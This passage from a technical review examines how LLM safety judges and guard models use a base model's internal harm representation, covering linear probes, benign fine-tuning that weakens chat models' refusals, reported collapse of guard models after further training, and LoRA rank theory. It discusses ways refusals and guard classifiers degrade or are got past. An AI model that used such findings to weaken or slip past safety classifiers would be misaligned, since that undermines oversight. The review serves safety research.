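| Guard B | 71.4 | 58.3 |
| Guard C | 84.4 | 96.9 |
| Guard D | 87.8 | 96.4 |

All four versions of HERALD had higher averages than three of the four guards, but only the OLMo2 version beat the best guard's average. In the paper's results, OLMo2 was also the only version that beat every guard on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, although the paper's text states that HERALD did so with every frozen model.

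These scores can't show how much of this ability comes from pretraining, because all four frozen models were instruction-tuned. They also don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning a judge. Mohammad and Bayazıt don't name the guards, so their base models and training labels are unknown. HERALD may also have benefited from training on WildGuardMix, since its test split is one of the eight test sets.

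A simpler baseline in the same paper, a linear classifier on the embedding layer, makes the trigger-word objection relevant again. At that layer each token has a vector, but the model hasn't yet combined information from different tokens. The classifier averaged 84.7 on OLMo2 and 79.0 on Llama, so most of HERALD's score was available from the words alone. Embeddings carry some of the word meaning the model learned in pretraining, so even this baseline relies partly on the prior.

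Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, identified harmful prompts using only the probabilities that a chat model gives to possible first tokens of its reply. They selected the 500 tokens whose probabilities differed most between harmful and harmless prompts in one chat model, and found that the same tokens helped identify harmful prompts in chat models from other developers. They attribute this signal to safety training, so it is evidence about what a judge inherits from an instruction-tuned base model rather than from pretraining.

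A cleaner comparison would fit a linear probe to a pretrained model and fine-tune a copy of that model as a judge, using the same labels for both. The difference in accuracy on unfamiliar prompts would show how much fine-tuning adds to what the probe can already detect.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A probe may find information that the model's output does not depend on. A written verdict depends only on how far *h* lies along the direction u_unsafe − u_safe. If harmful and harmless prompts differ only along a direction perpendicular to it, a probe on *h* can separate them while the model gives both the same verdict. Judge training would then only have to connect the existing distinction to the right words, which is a form of steering.

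Zhou and colleagues saw signs of such a connection forming. They converted activations from the middle layers into the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. In chat models, harmful prompts led to negative words and harmless prompts to positive ones. Base models didn't show this pattern, even though classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts about equally well in both types of model.

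*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that base models' activations vary along a chat model's refusal direction in much the same way as the chat model's own, and concluded that safety training reuses a feature that already exists. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction separately in the base and chat versions of OLMo-3, using the same prompts, and found an angle of about 81° between them, which suggests that safety training built most of the chat model's refusal direction.

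The two findings may be compatible. In a base model, harmful and harmless prompts can differ somewhat along the chat model's direction, even if they differ far more along another direction. The papers also studied different models.

Reblitz-Richardson tested what information the chat version of OLMo-3 uses in moral judgements and refusals by taking 42 pairs of matched requests and copying parts of the activations from one request in a pair to the other. Copying only the part along 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgements, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying the part along a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. So the model seems to make little use of the moral information behind its judgements when it decides whether to refuse.

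This conclusion is tentative even for OLMo-3, because the margin of error for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions affected refusal about as much as they affected moral judgement (85% and 79%). Models may therefore differ in which features they use as well as in which they have.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, after benign fine-tuning, fixed probes could still detect harmful requests in models that had become less likely to refuse them.

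A safety judge is more likely than a chatbot to use whatever harm features it has, because its training rewards correct verdicts directly. But that training also rewards using anything else that separates harmful from harmless training prompts, such as alarming words. Some evidence suggests that harm features can influence judgements. Reblitz-Richardson reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's judgements by adding a harm direction to its activations. A similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct disappeared in a stricter test that used a random direction of the same size as a control.

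The corresponding experiment for a fine-tuned judge would be to find the harm direction in the base model, remove it from the judge's activations, and count how many verdicts change. If most verdicts stayed the same, the judge would be relying on features it learned from its labels, or on base-model features that the probe missed.

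## What does fine-tuning change inside the model?

Fine-tuning can change how a model answers harmful requests while leaving its internal separation of harmful from harmless requests almost intact. The best evidence comes from chat models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. There is much less evidence on judges, and one experiment with guard models appears to show the opposite.

### Frozen probes on 138 chat models

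Training a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank, but started to write a plan after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. It still refused after the same amount of training on maths word problems instead.

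A fine-tuned model that complies with harmful requests may no longer distinguish them internally from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and comply anyway. To find out, the researchers fitted linear probes for this distinction on eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. They reused the original probes to test whether the distinction still lay along the same direction, since a new probe could succeed by finding it along a different one.

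LoRA at rank 16 produced 120 of the 138 versions, using five datasets and three seeds for each chat model. Two of the datasets covered general instructions, and the other three covered coding requests, maths problems and medical exam questions. Full fine-tuning of two of the chat models produced the remaining 18 versions.

The researchers read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, which adds a few tokens after the request to start the chatbot's turn. The model computes the first word of its reply at the template's last token.

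AUC is not very informative here, because the probes scored nearly 1 before fine-tuning and could lose a lot of separation without ranking many requests wrongly. The main measure is therefore retained separation:

separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation within the groups

retained separation = separation after fine-tuning / separation before fine-tuning

Suppose a probe's scores average 5 for harmful requests and −5 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The separation is 10 / 1 = 10. After fine-tuning, the harmful average falls to 0.3, the harmless average stays at −5, and the standard deviation rises to 1.3 in each group. The separation is now 5.3 / 1.3 ≈ 4.1, so the retained separation is 0.41. If the scores are bell-shaped, the AUC is still about 0.998. But a cut-off at 0, which used to catch nearly every harmful request,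 now misses about 41% of them.

The scores are invented, but the gap shrinks and the spread grows by the median amounts that Cao and colleagues measured at the template's last token in the 84 models, out of 138, whose refusals had weakened. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests that a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

| Frozen probe | Request's last token | Template's last token |
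|---|---|---|
| Median retained separation, refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retained separation, refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Lowest AUC in any fine-tuned model | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old cut-off, refusal weakened | 3% at most | 39% (median) |

At the request's last token, the probes worked as well as before fine-tuning, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, harmful requests moved toward the harmless side. Across all 138 models, larger increases in harmful compliance went with less separation between harmful and harmless requests at the template's last token, with a rank correlation of −0.87. The correlation at the request's last token was only 0.16.

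Individual requests followed the same pattern. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 in the original chat model and harmful ones average 1, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model complied with had a median of 0.39 at the template's last token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the request's last token, the ones it complied with were still at 0.95.

Some of the change at the template's last token is unrelated to harm. A frozen probe for request length also lost separation there, keeping 0.72 of its separation in models that still refused and 0.58 in models whose refusal weakened. The harm probe kept more than the length probe in the first group and much less in the second, so its loss of separation tracks refusal more closely than the length probe's does.

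### Full fine-tuning also preserved the distinction

A low-rank adapter might preserve the harm distinction simply because it changes the model in few directions. The table tests this explanation by comparing low-rank adapters with full fine-tunes on the same two chat models and three datasets. The last column shows how far the activation at a request's last token moved, as a multiple of the original distance between the average harmful and harmless activations.

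| Model and method | Harmful compliance | Retained, request | Retained, template | Movement, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 34–59% | 1.03–1.06 | 0.27–0.34 | 0.56–0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 54–84% | 0.98–1.05 | 0.23–0.26 | 1.02–1.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 23–34% | 1.01–1.02 | 0.44–0.53 | 0.45–0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, full | 41–71% | 1.02–1.07 | 0.32–0.41 | 0.72–0.94 |

Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more and moved the activations further, yet the frozen probes still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Low rank therefore can't be the reason that the distinction survived. The activations moved a long way, but mostly without bringing the two kinds of request closer together along the direction that the probe measures. Tsatsos's results are consistent with this, since those probes kept working in later versions of a base model even though the harm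 direction had rotated.

The near-perfect AUCs partly reflect an easy test, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. On requests from unfamiliar datasets, the probes were weaker even before fine-tuning, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.96 for telling harmful requests from ordinary ones and 0.67 to 0.93 for telling them from harmless but alarming ones. Fine-tuning also reduced the separation more on these unfamiliar requests, where a judge's prior should matter most. In the models whose refusals had weakened, the median retained separation at the request's last token was 0.84.

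### From chat models to judges

None of these models was a judge. Their training data had no safety labels, so nothing in the training rewarded a change in how they separated harmful from harmless requests. Judge training acts directly on that distinction and usually involves more data. Alderete and colleagues report about 10,000 to 87,000 training examples for the widely used open guards, whereas each model here had 1,600.

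If the safety labels mostly agree with the base model's harm distinction, training would tend to preserve it and might sharpen it. If the labels contradict it, training could erase the distinction, or leave it in place and base the verdict on something else. The experiment doesn't establish which of these happens. It does show that a model's answers can change a lot while its harm distinction stays almost the same, so a judge that disagrees with its base model may still have the base model's concept of harm.

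A judge computes the first word of its verdict at the end of its template, which is where the readout changed in the chat models. A probe applied only at the end of the user's prompt could therefore miss a change that affects the verdict.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test by fine-tuning six chat models to comply with harmful requests. Frozen probes mostly still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but their old cut-offs often stopped working. Base models without any safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as the chat models did, which suggests that much of the surviving distinction came from pretraining. But the fine-tuning rewarded compliance, which a model can learn without learning that the requests are harmless. Training a judge on labels that call harmful requests "safe" is more directly a push to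 change the distinction itself.

### The reported collapse of guard models

A company might train its guard model further on ordinary text from its own field, such as clinical conversations. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues tested the risks of this on Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian. They trained each guard on 2,000 Alpaca examples, using rank-8 LoRA on a compressed copy of the model. They concluded that such training can destroy a guard's internal separation of harmful from harmless prompts.

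They measured the separation with a Fisher score:

Fisher score = distance between the harmful and harmless averages / (spread of harmful + spread of harmless)

where the spread is the average distance of a group's activations from their own average. They also used CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares how similar the prompts' activations are to one another before and after training. A CKA of 1 means that the pattern of similarities is the same, and 0 means that the two patterns have nothing in common.

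| Before → after training | Granite Guardian | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Distance between averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| CKA with the original model | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |
| Replies counted as refusals | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |

Only Granite Guardian's separation collapsed. Llama Guard 3 lost about a quarter of its Fisher score. WildGuard's score rose slightly, although its group averages moved closer together, because the spread within each group shrank more.

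The zeros for Granite Guardian are suspicious. A distance of 0.00 means that the average activation was practically the same for requests about ransomware as for factual questions. The similarity between each prompt's old and new activations was also 0.00. Both measurements would be 0.00 if every recorded activation were zero, which a numerical fault could cause. A broken model would also explain why all of the guard's replies became unclassifiable. Hossain and colleagues instead attribute the result to forgetting, and their modified training method did preserve most of the guard's separation. Repeating the experiment with another seed would help decide between these explanations.

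The refusal figures are weak evidence about the guards' verdicts. The researchers searched the replies to 20 harmful prompts for words that signal refusal or compliance, but a guard is meant to label prompts, not refuse them. By this measure, 90% of the original Llama Guard 3's replies were ambiguous, although "unsafe" would have been a correct answer. The internal measures also rest on only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 different harmless ones.

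### Why the two experiments differ

Token position could explain part of the contrast. Hossain and colleagues measured activations at the final token of the input. If that was the template's last token, a loss of separation in Llama Guard 3 would be consistent with the loss seen there in the chat models. Their reported scores also come from the final layer, where the activation mostly serves to choose the next word, whereas Cao and colleagues summarised layers from halfway through the model to just before the end.

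Hossain and colleagues recalculated the Fisher score on each trained model, which is more like fitting a new probe than using a frozen one. In the chat models with weakened refusals, new probes at the template's last token retained 0.67 of the original separation, while frozen probes retained 0.38. Recalculating the score should therefore make the damage look smaller, so it can't explain why the guards look worse.

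However, the Fisher score can be low even when a probe would work well, because it counts spread in every direction. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group, and the two groups' averages are 10 apart. The typical distance from a group's average is √4,096 = 64, so the Fisher score is 10 / (64 + 64) ≈ 0.08. Yet a probe that measures only along the line between the averages would separate the groups almost perfectly. Llama Guard 3's lower score may therefore overstate how much usable information it lost.

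Hossain and colleagues propose that guards are more fragile because they concentrate safety information in a few directions, which later training can easily overwrite. But Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did not collapse, which suggests that this explanation does not hold for guards in general. Harsher training probably doesn't explain the fragility either. The guards received about 190 updates, compared with 200 for the chat models, and their learning rate was a tenth of the rate Cao and colleagues used for LoRA, although the guards' adapters covered more of the model's weight matrices.

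The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning erases a judge's harm distinction, and WildGuard's result suggests that the distinction can survive. A much better test would run frozen probes on all three guards, at both token positions and with several hundred prompts.

### Reusing existing mechanisms

Earlier research gives some reason to expect that fine-tuning builds on what a model can already do. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*) studied small models with known abilities. In one task, a model that could count one letter in a string had to learn to count another. Suppose the model can already count *a*s and must learn to count *b*s, and every training string has three more *b*s than *a*s. The model can get every training example right by counting the *a*s and adding three, but it will fail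 on strings where the difference isn't three.

Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often learned only a small adjustment to the original model, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons could bring back the old behaviour, and a linear probe could still recover the original model's answers. Most of the tasks were artificial, though, and the researchers deliberately used low learning rates. A safety judge could learn a wrapper too. If its training labels differ from the base model's concept of harm only in strictness, the judge can fit them by adjusting how strict it is. It might then repeat the base model's mistakes on prompts unlike those in its training data.

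*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) found something similar in a standard language model. Fine-tuning on arithmetic had made the model much better at tracking which properties belong to which object in a text. The fine-tuned model used the same circuit as the base model (a circuit is a group of components that work together on a task), and each part had the same role. The improvement came mostly from better information about the position of the correct object.

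In both studies, the model's old ability was useful for the new task. The same is true when a judge is trained on most safety labels, because they match the base model's judgments about bombs and fraud. It is not true when the labels mark cake recipes as unsafe.

Fine-tuning can also change how an existing signal affects the output. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on 100 harmless examples could remove most of a chat model's refusals. They converted activations from each layer into words, as Zhou and colleagues did in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without changing any weights.

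Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between the original and fine-tuned models, and found that the last layer had the most influence on whether the model refused. Cao and colleagues saw the change begin earlier, by halfway through the network in five of their eight models. The two groups agree that information about harm survives ordinary fine-tuning, but they differ on where its connection to the answer changes.

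### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A judge built on a chat model inherits both an internal representation of which requests are harmful and a tendency to refuse some of them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by examining cases where they conflict, such as harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the last token of the chat template they were closer to those for harmless requests that it answered.

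They then tested whether the two signals have different effects. They described a harmless request to the model, such as one about making a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harm direction to the model's activations tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same direction makes a model refuse harmless requests in an ordinary chat. In Llama 2, the two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only around 0.1. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

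This test asks a question close to the one a safety judge answers, so an untrained verdict can depend on the harm signal as well as the refusal signal. Judge training could use either signal, since both predict the labels on ordinary prompts. Which one it uses would matter for harmless prompts that sound alarming. In the original chat models that Cao and colleagues studied, probes at the template's last token flagged 47% to 83% of such prompts, compared with 1% to 6% for probes at the request's last token. Some of this difference comes from stricter cut-offs at the request's last token, where the probes caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets. Still, a judge that relied mainly on the refusal signal would probably raise false alarms on harmless prompts that the chat model refuses.

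Zhao and colleagues also turned the harm signal into a classifier, Latent Guard. On harmful prompts that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was correct 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 has a different base model, so the gap doesn't show that judge training discarded useful information.

### When LoRA adds a constant vector

In some cases, researchers can describe almost everything a LoRA adapter does as adding one vector to the model's activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to choose either the risky or the safe option in various scenarios. The training data never identified which option was risky, but the trained models could still describe themselves as risk-taking or cautious.

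Wang and colleagues used a rank-64 adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens. Half the tokens came from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors pointed along the same line, although the adapter could have used 64 independent directions. Training a single vector instead of an adapter worked as well or better on this task. For the model trained to be safe, the words closest to the adapter's average direction included "cautious" and "lowering". The researchers suggest that the base model already represents the concept, and that training finds a vector that moves the activations toward it.

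If judge training did this along the harm direction, it would change the judge's threshold but not its ranking of prompts. Let *d* stand for u_unsafe − u_safe, so that the judge's score is d · h, and suppose training adds the same vector *v* to every final activation. The new score is

d · (h + v) = d · h + d · v

The last term is the same for every prompt. If *v* lies along a harm direction that points toward "unsafe", the term is positive and raises every score. In the invented example below, the term adds 1 to each score, and the judge flags any prompt that scores above 0.

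| Request | Old score | New score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | 3 | 4 | unsafe → unsafe |
| How to pick a lock | −0.5 | 0.5 | safe → unsafe |
| A nurse's question about a dose | −1.5 | −0.5 | safe → safe |
| How to make a cake | −4 | −3 | safe → safe |

The order of the four requests is the same, so the AUC can't change. An operator could get the same verdicts from the old judge by lowering its cut-off from a probability of 0.5 to about 0.27. A shift large enough to flag the cake recipe (greater than 4) would also flag the other three requests, so no constant shift could make the judge flag the recipe and pass the nurse's question. Training that only adds a constant vector at this point can therefore shift the judge's prior but can't change how it ranks requests.

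This is exact only for a vector added to the final activation. Later layers can turn a constant vector added earlier into different changes for different prompts. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to take risks only if a trigger phrase was present. Adding the same vector at the last token every time was enough to produce the conditional behaviour.

There are two other reasons not to assume that judge training works this way. In two of the tasks Wang and colleagues studied, the trained vector applied only at particular tokens, such as a code name for a city. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) argues from a small study that training on preference pairs spreads an adapter's changes over many directions.

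Results from actual judges suggest that training does more than move a cut-off. In the SORRY-Bench experiment by Xie and colleagues, the trained Mistral judge correctly identified 93.4% of fulfilments and 91.1% of refusals. If its scores before training were bell-shaped with equal spread in both groups, moving the cut-off to match that result on fulfilments would have left it identifying only about 67% of refusals. The Llama judge improved on both groups, which moving the cut-off alone could not achieve. However, the untrained models often refused to give a verdict, so their answers may understate how well they ranked the responses.

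## How much can a low-rank adapter change, and does full fine-tuning change more?

A rank-one adapter can reverse a concept that a model already represents along a single direction. Suppose an activation *h* has two numbers, the first measuring how harmful a request is and the second how much it concerns chemistry. The unit harm direction is u = (1, 0), and a request for bomb instructions gives h = (3, 1). Adding the rank-one matrix −2uuᵀ to the identity matrix I gives

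(I − 2uuᵀ)h = h − 2(u · h)u = (3, 1) − (6, 0) = (−3, 1)

The request still concerns chemistry, but it is now as far on the harmless side as it was on the harmful side. The same matrix moves a harmless request from (−3, 1) to (3, 1). Replacing −2 with −1 would erase the harm signal, and replacing it with +1 would double the signal.

A real layer has a weight matrix W in place of the identity in this example. Reversing the harm direction u just before applying W changes the matrix to W − 2(Wu)uᵀ, and the added term still has rank one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, storing that term takes 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as the full matrix.

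A rank-one adapter can also connect an existing concept to a new verdict. If the base model represents cakes along a direction *c*, then adding vcᵀ to a weight matrix shifts the output along *v* whenever the input represents cakes, and *v* could be the direction that leads to "unsafe". A very low-rank adapter could therefore teach a judge to flag cake recipes, which the base model treats as harmless.

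Building a concept that the base model lacks is harder. Suppose a pharmacy wants its judge to flag any reply that gives a child's dose for an adult or an adult's dose for a child. The model has one feature for the patient (*a* = 1 for a child, −1 for an adult) and one for the dose (*b* = 1 for a child's, −1 for an adult's), but none for whether the two match. A weighted sum gives each reply the score

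w₁a + w₂b + k

The scores of the two mismatched cases add up to 2k because the other terms cancel, and so do the scores of the two matched cases. No choice of weights can therefore put both mismatches above zero and both matches below it, so no adapter on a single linear layer can solve this problem, even at full rank. Creating a "mismatch" feature would take several layers with a nonlinearity between them. If the base model already had that feature, a rank-one change would be enough, so the rank a judge needs depends on which features its base model already has.

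### What an adapter can represent

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved how much rank is enough to turn one network into another. Their simplest case has no nonlinear steps. The frozen model is a chain of L weight matrices, the target is a single matrix, and E is the difference between the target and the product of the frozen matrices. If each frozen matrix gets an adapter of rank R, then under a mild assumption the smallest possible error is

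error = the (RL + 1)th largest singular value of E

where the singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. Ranks therefore add up across layers. Take matrices of 16 by 16 and a chain of two. Adapters of rank 8 can correct 2 × 8 = 16 directions, which is all of them, so the error is zero. If the frozen model already matches the target in all but four directions, rank 2 is enough.

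For fully connected networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, Zeng and Lee divide the frozen layers into groups of M and use each group to imitate one layer of the target. An exact match exists if

R ≥ (largest rank of the difference between a target layer and its group) / M

For networks of width D with random weights, R ≥ D/M is always enough. The theorem assumes that both networks have the same width, that inputs are bounded, and that training can also change the biases. It also assumes that certain matrices are invertible, which holds with probability 1 for random weights. In an experiment with width 16 and a frozen network twice as deep as the target, the error was close to zero at rank 8 and above, as the formula predicts.

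For transformers, the result covers two models of the same size. Adapters with a rank of half the embedding size are enough, which is 2,048 for a model with 4,096 numbers per token. The proof leaves out the skip connections that all real language models use to carry each token's vector around a layer.

A rank of 2,048 is far above the 16 that many judges use, but it is only a guarantee for the worst case, in which the frozen model has nothing in common with the target. The adapters then need about as many weights as the target itself, or more, and up to twice as many in the fully connected case. A judge that shares most of its computation with its base model needs to change much less.

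Zeng and Lee also proved that LoRA can reproduce targets that training only the later layers cannot. If the first layer of a random network stays frozen, no change to the later layers can reproduce even a one-layer target. A judge made by adding a new head to a frozen base model has a similar limitation, because the head can use only what the earlier layers compute. An adapter on every layer avoids this limitation in principle, so low rank alone doesn't force a judge to keep its prior.

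### Whether training finds the adapter

These theorems prove that a suitable adapter exists, but Zeng and Lee explicitly leave out optimisation and generalisation. Training might get stuck before reaching that adapter, or reach a different one that fits the labels equally well. For example, if every unsafe recipe in the training data is for a cake and every safe text is about something other than food, an adapter that flags all recipes has the same training loss as one that flags only cake recipes.

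Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, give a condition under which training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum, a point that looks best from nearby but is worse than the best adapter overall. Let r* be the rank of the best solution, and let κ be the ratio between the sharpest and the flattest curvature of the training loss along low-rank directions. Their condition is equivalent to

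r / r* > (κ − 1)²

If the best solution has rank 2 and κ is 3, the guarantee holds for any adapter rank above 8, such as 16. If κ is 5, the rank has to exceed 32. The guarantee is for an adapter on one weight matrix, trained with a penalty on large weights. A rank below the threshold may still work.

The curvature depends on the training data. If no training prompt asks about drug doses, changing how the model treats doses hardly affects the loss, so the loss is almost flat in that direction. κ is then very large, and extra rank helps little. If training also penalizes large weights, it doesn't favor changes in directions that don't affect how well the model fits the labels, so the base model's behavior there is likely to remain.

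### How much data the rank requires

More rank means more numbers to estimate from the same labels. In *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026), the expected excess loss, which is the loss beyond that of the best possible adapter, grows in proportion to

rd / n

where *d* is the width of the matrix and *n* the number of training examples. This applies once the rank *r* is at least r*. Below r*, the adapter can't represent the solution, and the excess loss has a floor that no amount of data removes. In the paper's numerical example, the width is 512, there are 10,000 examples and r* is 8.

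| Rank | Error from too little rank | Error from limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

The theory assumes that a low-rank solution exists and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it. Two of its theorems also appear to conflict. One implies that no method can do better than rd/n when the rank is higher than necessary, while another describes a method whose error depends only on r*.

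Arunan J also trained two small language models on 500 examples each of sentiment and paraphrase tasks, at ranks from 1 to 128. The loss was lowest at rank 8 or 32 and rose at 128. RoBERTa changed the most, with its sentiment accuracy falling from 90.0% at rank 32 to 64.8% at rank 128. However, setting α equal to the rank cancelled the usual division by *r*. Because the learning rate was also fixed, the first updates to the weights grew with the rank. The drop at rank 128 may therefore come from steps that were too large, so it is weak evidence that high rank itself does harm.

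### Adapters use less rank than they have

An adapter can have a high rank on paper and still act mostly along a few directions. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured this with the effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of the *i*th singular value in the sum of them all,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

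An adapter with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of their sum and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Sawada and Goyal trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of maths problems, translations and instructions in Hausa. The adapters used a smaller share of their rank as the rank rose.

| Configured rank | Effective rank | Share used |
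|---|---|---|
| 256 | 145 | 57% |
| 512 | 265 | 52% |
| 896 | 361 | 40% |

The rank-896 adapter could have represented any change to the matrices in this experiment, because 896 is their maximum rank. The training process must therefore have concentrated its changes in fewer directions. Full fine-tuning of the same matrices spread the changes across more directions. On the Hausa data alone, they had an effective rank of 806, compared with 341 for LoRA.

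When an adapter has low effective rank, its remaining directions can still be useful, since a small change can matter if many prompts depend on it. When Sawada and Goyal added a penalty that made adapters use their rank more evenly, models with large adapters lost less of their earlier knowledge. At rank 4, the penalty helped little, and a strong penalty made the adapter fit its training data worse. The smallest rank in these experiments was 4 and most were far above 16, so the results are better evidence about why raising a judge's rank may help less than expected than about whether a rank-16 judge has unused capacity.

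### Safety training at rank one

Full fine-tuning may change many more directions than a task requires. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They measured the stable rank of the changes that full fine-tuning made to the 14B model. Stable rank is another way to count the directions that matter, and it equals the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It was between about 40 and 100 for most layers.

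LoRA at rank one made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and it preserved much more of their ability in maths, science and coding. Higher ranks did not improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning. In the 14B model, it was often enough to train rank-one adapters on one type of matrix in 16 of the 48 layers, a total of 16 directions, provided they were the middle layers.

The paper's explanation is that refusing harmful requests is a low-dimensional task. The base model's prior may make it low-dimensional. If a model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, training only has to connect that distinction to a refusal, much as the rank-one matrix vcᵀ connects cakes to "unsafe". The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, which agrees with the distinction most models already make. A policy that contradicted that distinction might need a higher-rank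 adapter.

There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to judges. The safety score covers only harmful questions, so a model could score well by refusing every question that sounds alarming, including harmless ones. LoRA's advantage also disappeared when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters. In their theory, an adapter with more rank than it needs damages only a small part of an ability that depends on many directions. They suggest that following instructions, the ability they wanted to preserve in this model, depends on fewer directions than reasoning does, so the adapter would damage a larger part of it.

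### Early evidence that LoRA learns less and forgets less

Research from 2024 suggested that LoRA leaves a model closer to its starting point than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared the two methods on code and maths. According to Alderete and colleagues' summary, adapters of rank 16 and 64 learned less than full fine-tuning, and rank 256 closed the gap only in instruction tuning. The changes made by full fine-tuning needed a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter to account for 90% of their variance.

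The adapters also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. After instruction tuning on code, the model's average score on tests of those abilities was 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. In maths, the score with a rank-256 adapter was only slightly higher than with full fine-tuning (0.567 against 0.559).

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well and found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, so LoRA doesn't forget less simply because it learns less. The two methods also reached different solutions. LoRA added strong new directions to the weight matrices, nearly perpendicular to the existing ones, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. But at high learning rates, LoRA produced many of them and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

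For a judge, forgetting would include losing its base model's concept of harm, so these results suggest that a LoRA judge keeps more of its prior. But the experiments measured general abilities and language modelling rather than concepts of harm. In the chat models that Cao and colleagues studied, frozen probes for harm worked about as well after full fine-tuning as after LoRA.

Later work also makes the rule look less general. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still caused a substantial loss of earlier abilities, and that penalizing changes to important weights recovered about four percentage points. In Sawada and Goyal's mixed-data experiment, LoRA at the highest possible rank learned the new material better than full fine-tuning of the same matrices but became worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Full fine-tuning also seems to produce the new directions.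 By Sawada and Goyal's measure, directions with no close match in the original weights accounted for 96% of the total singular values after LoRA and 94% after full fine-tuning.

### When LoRA keeps up

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) examines when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. It tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. On small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final loss.

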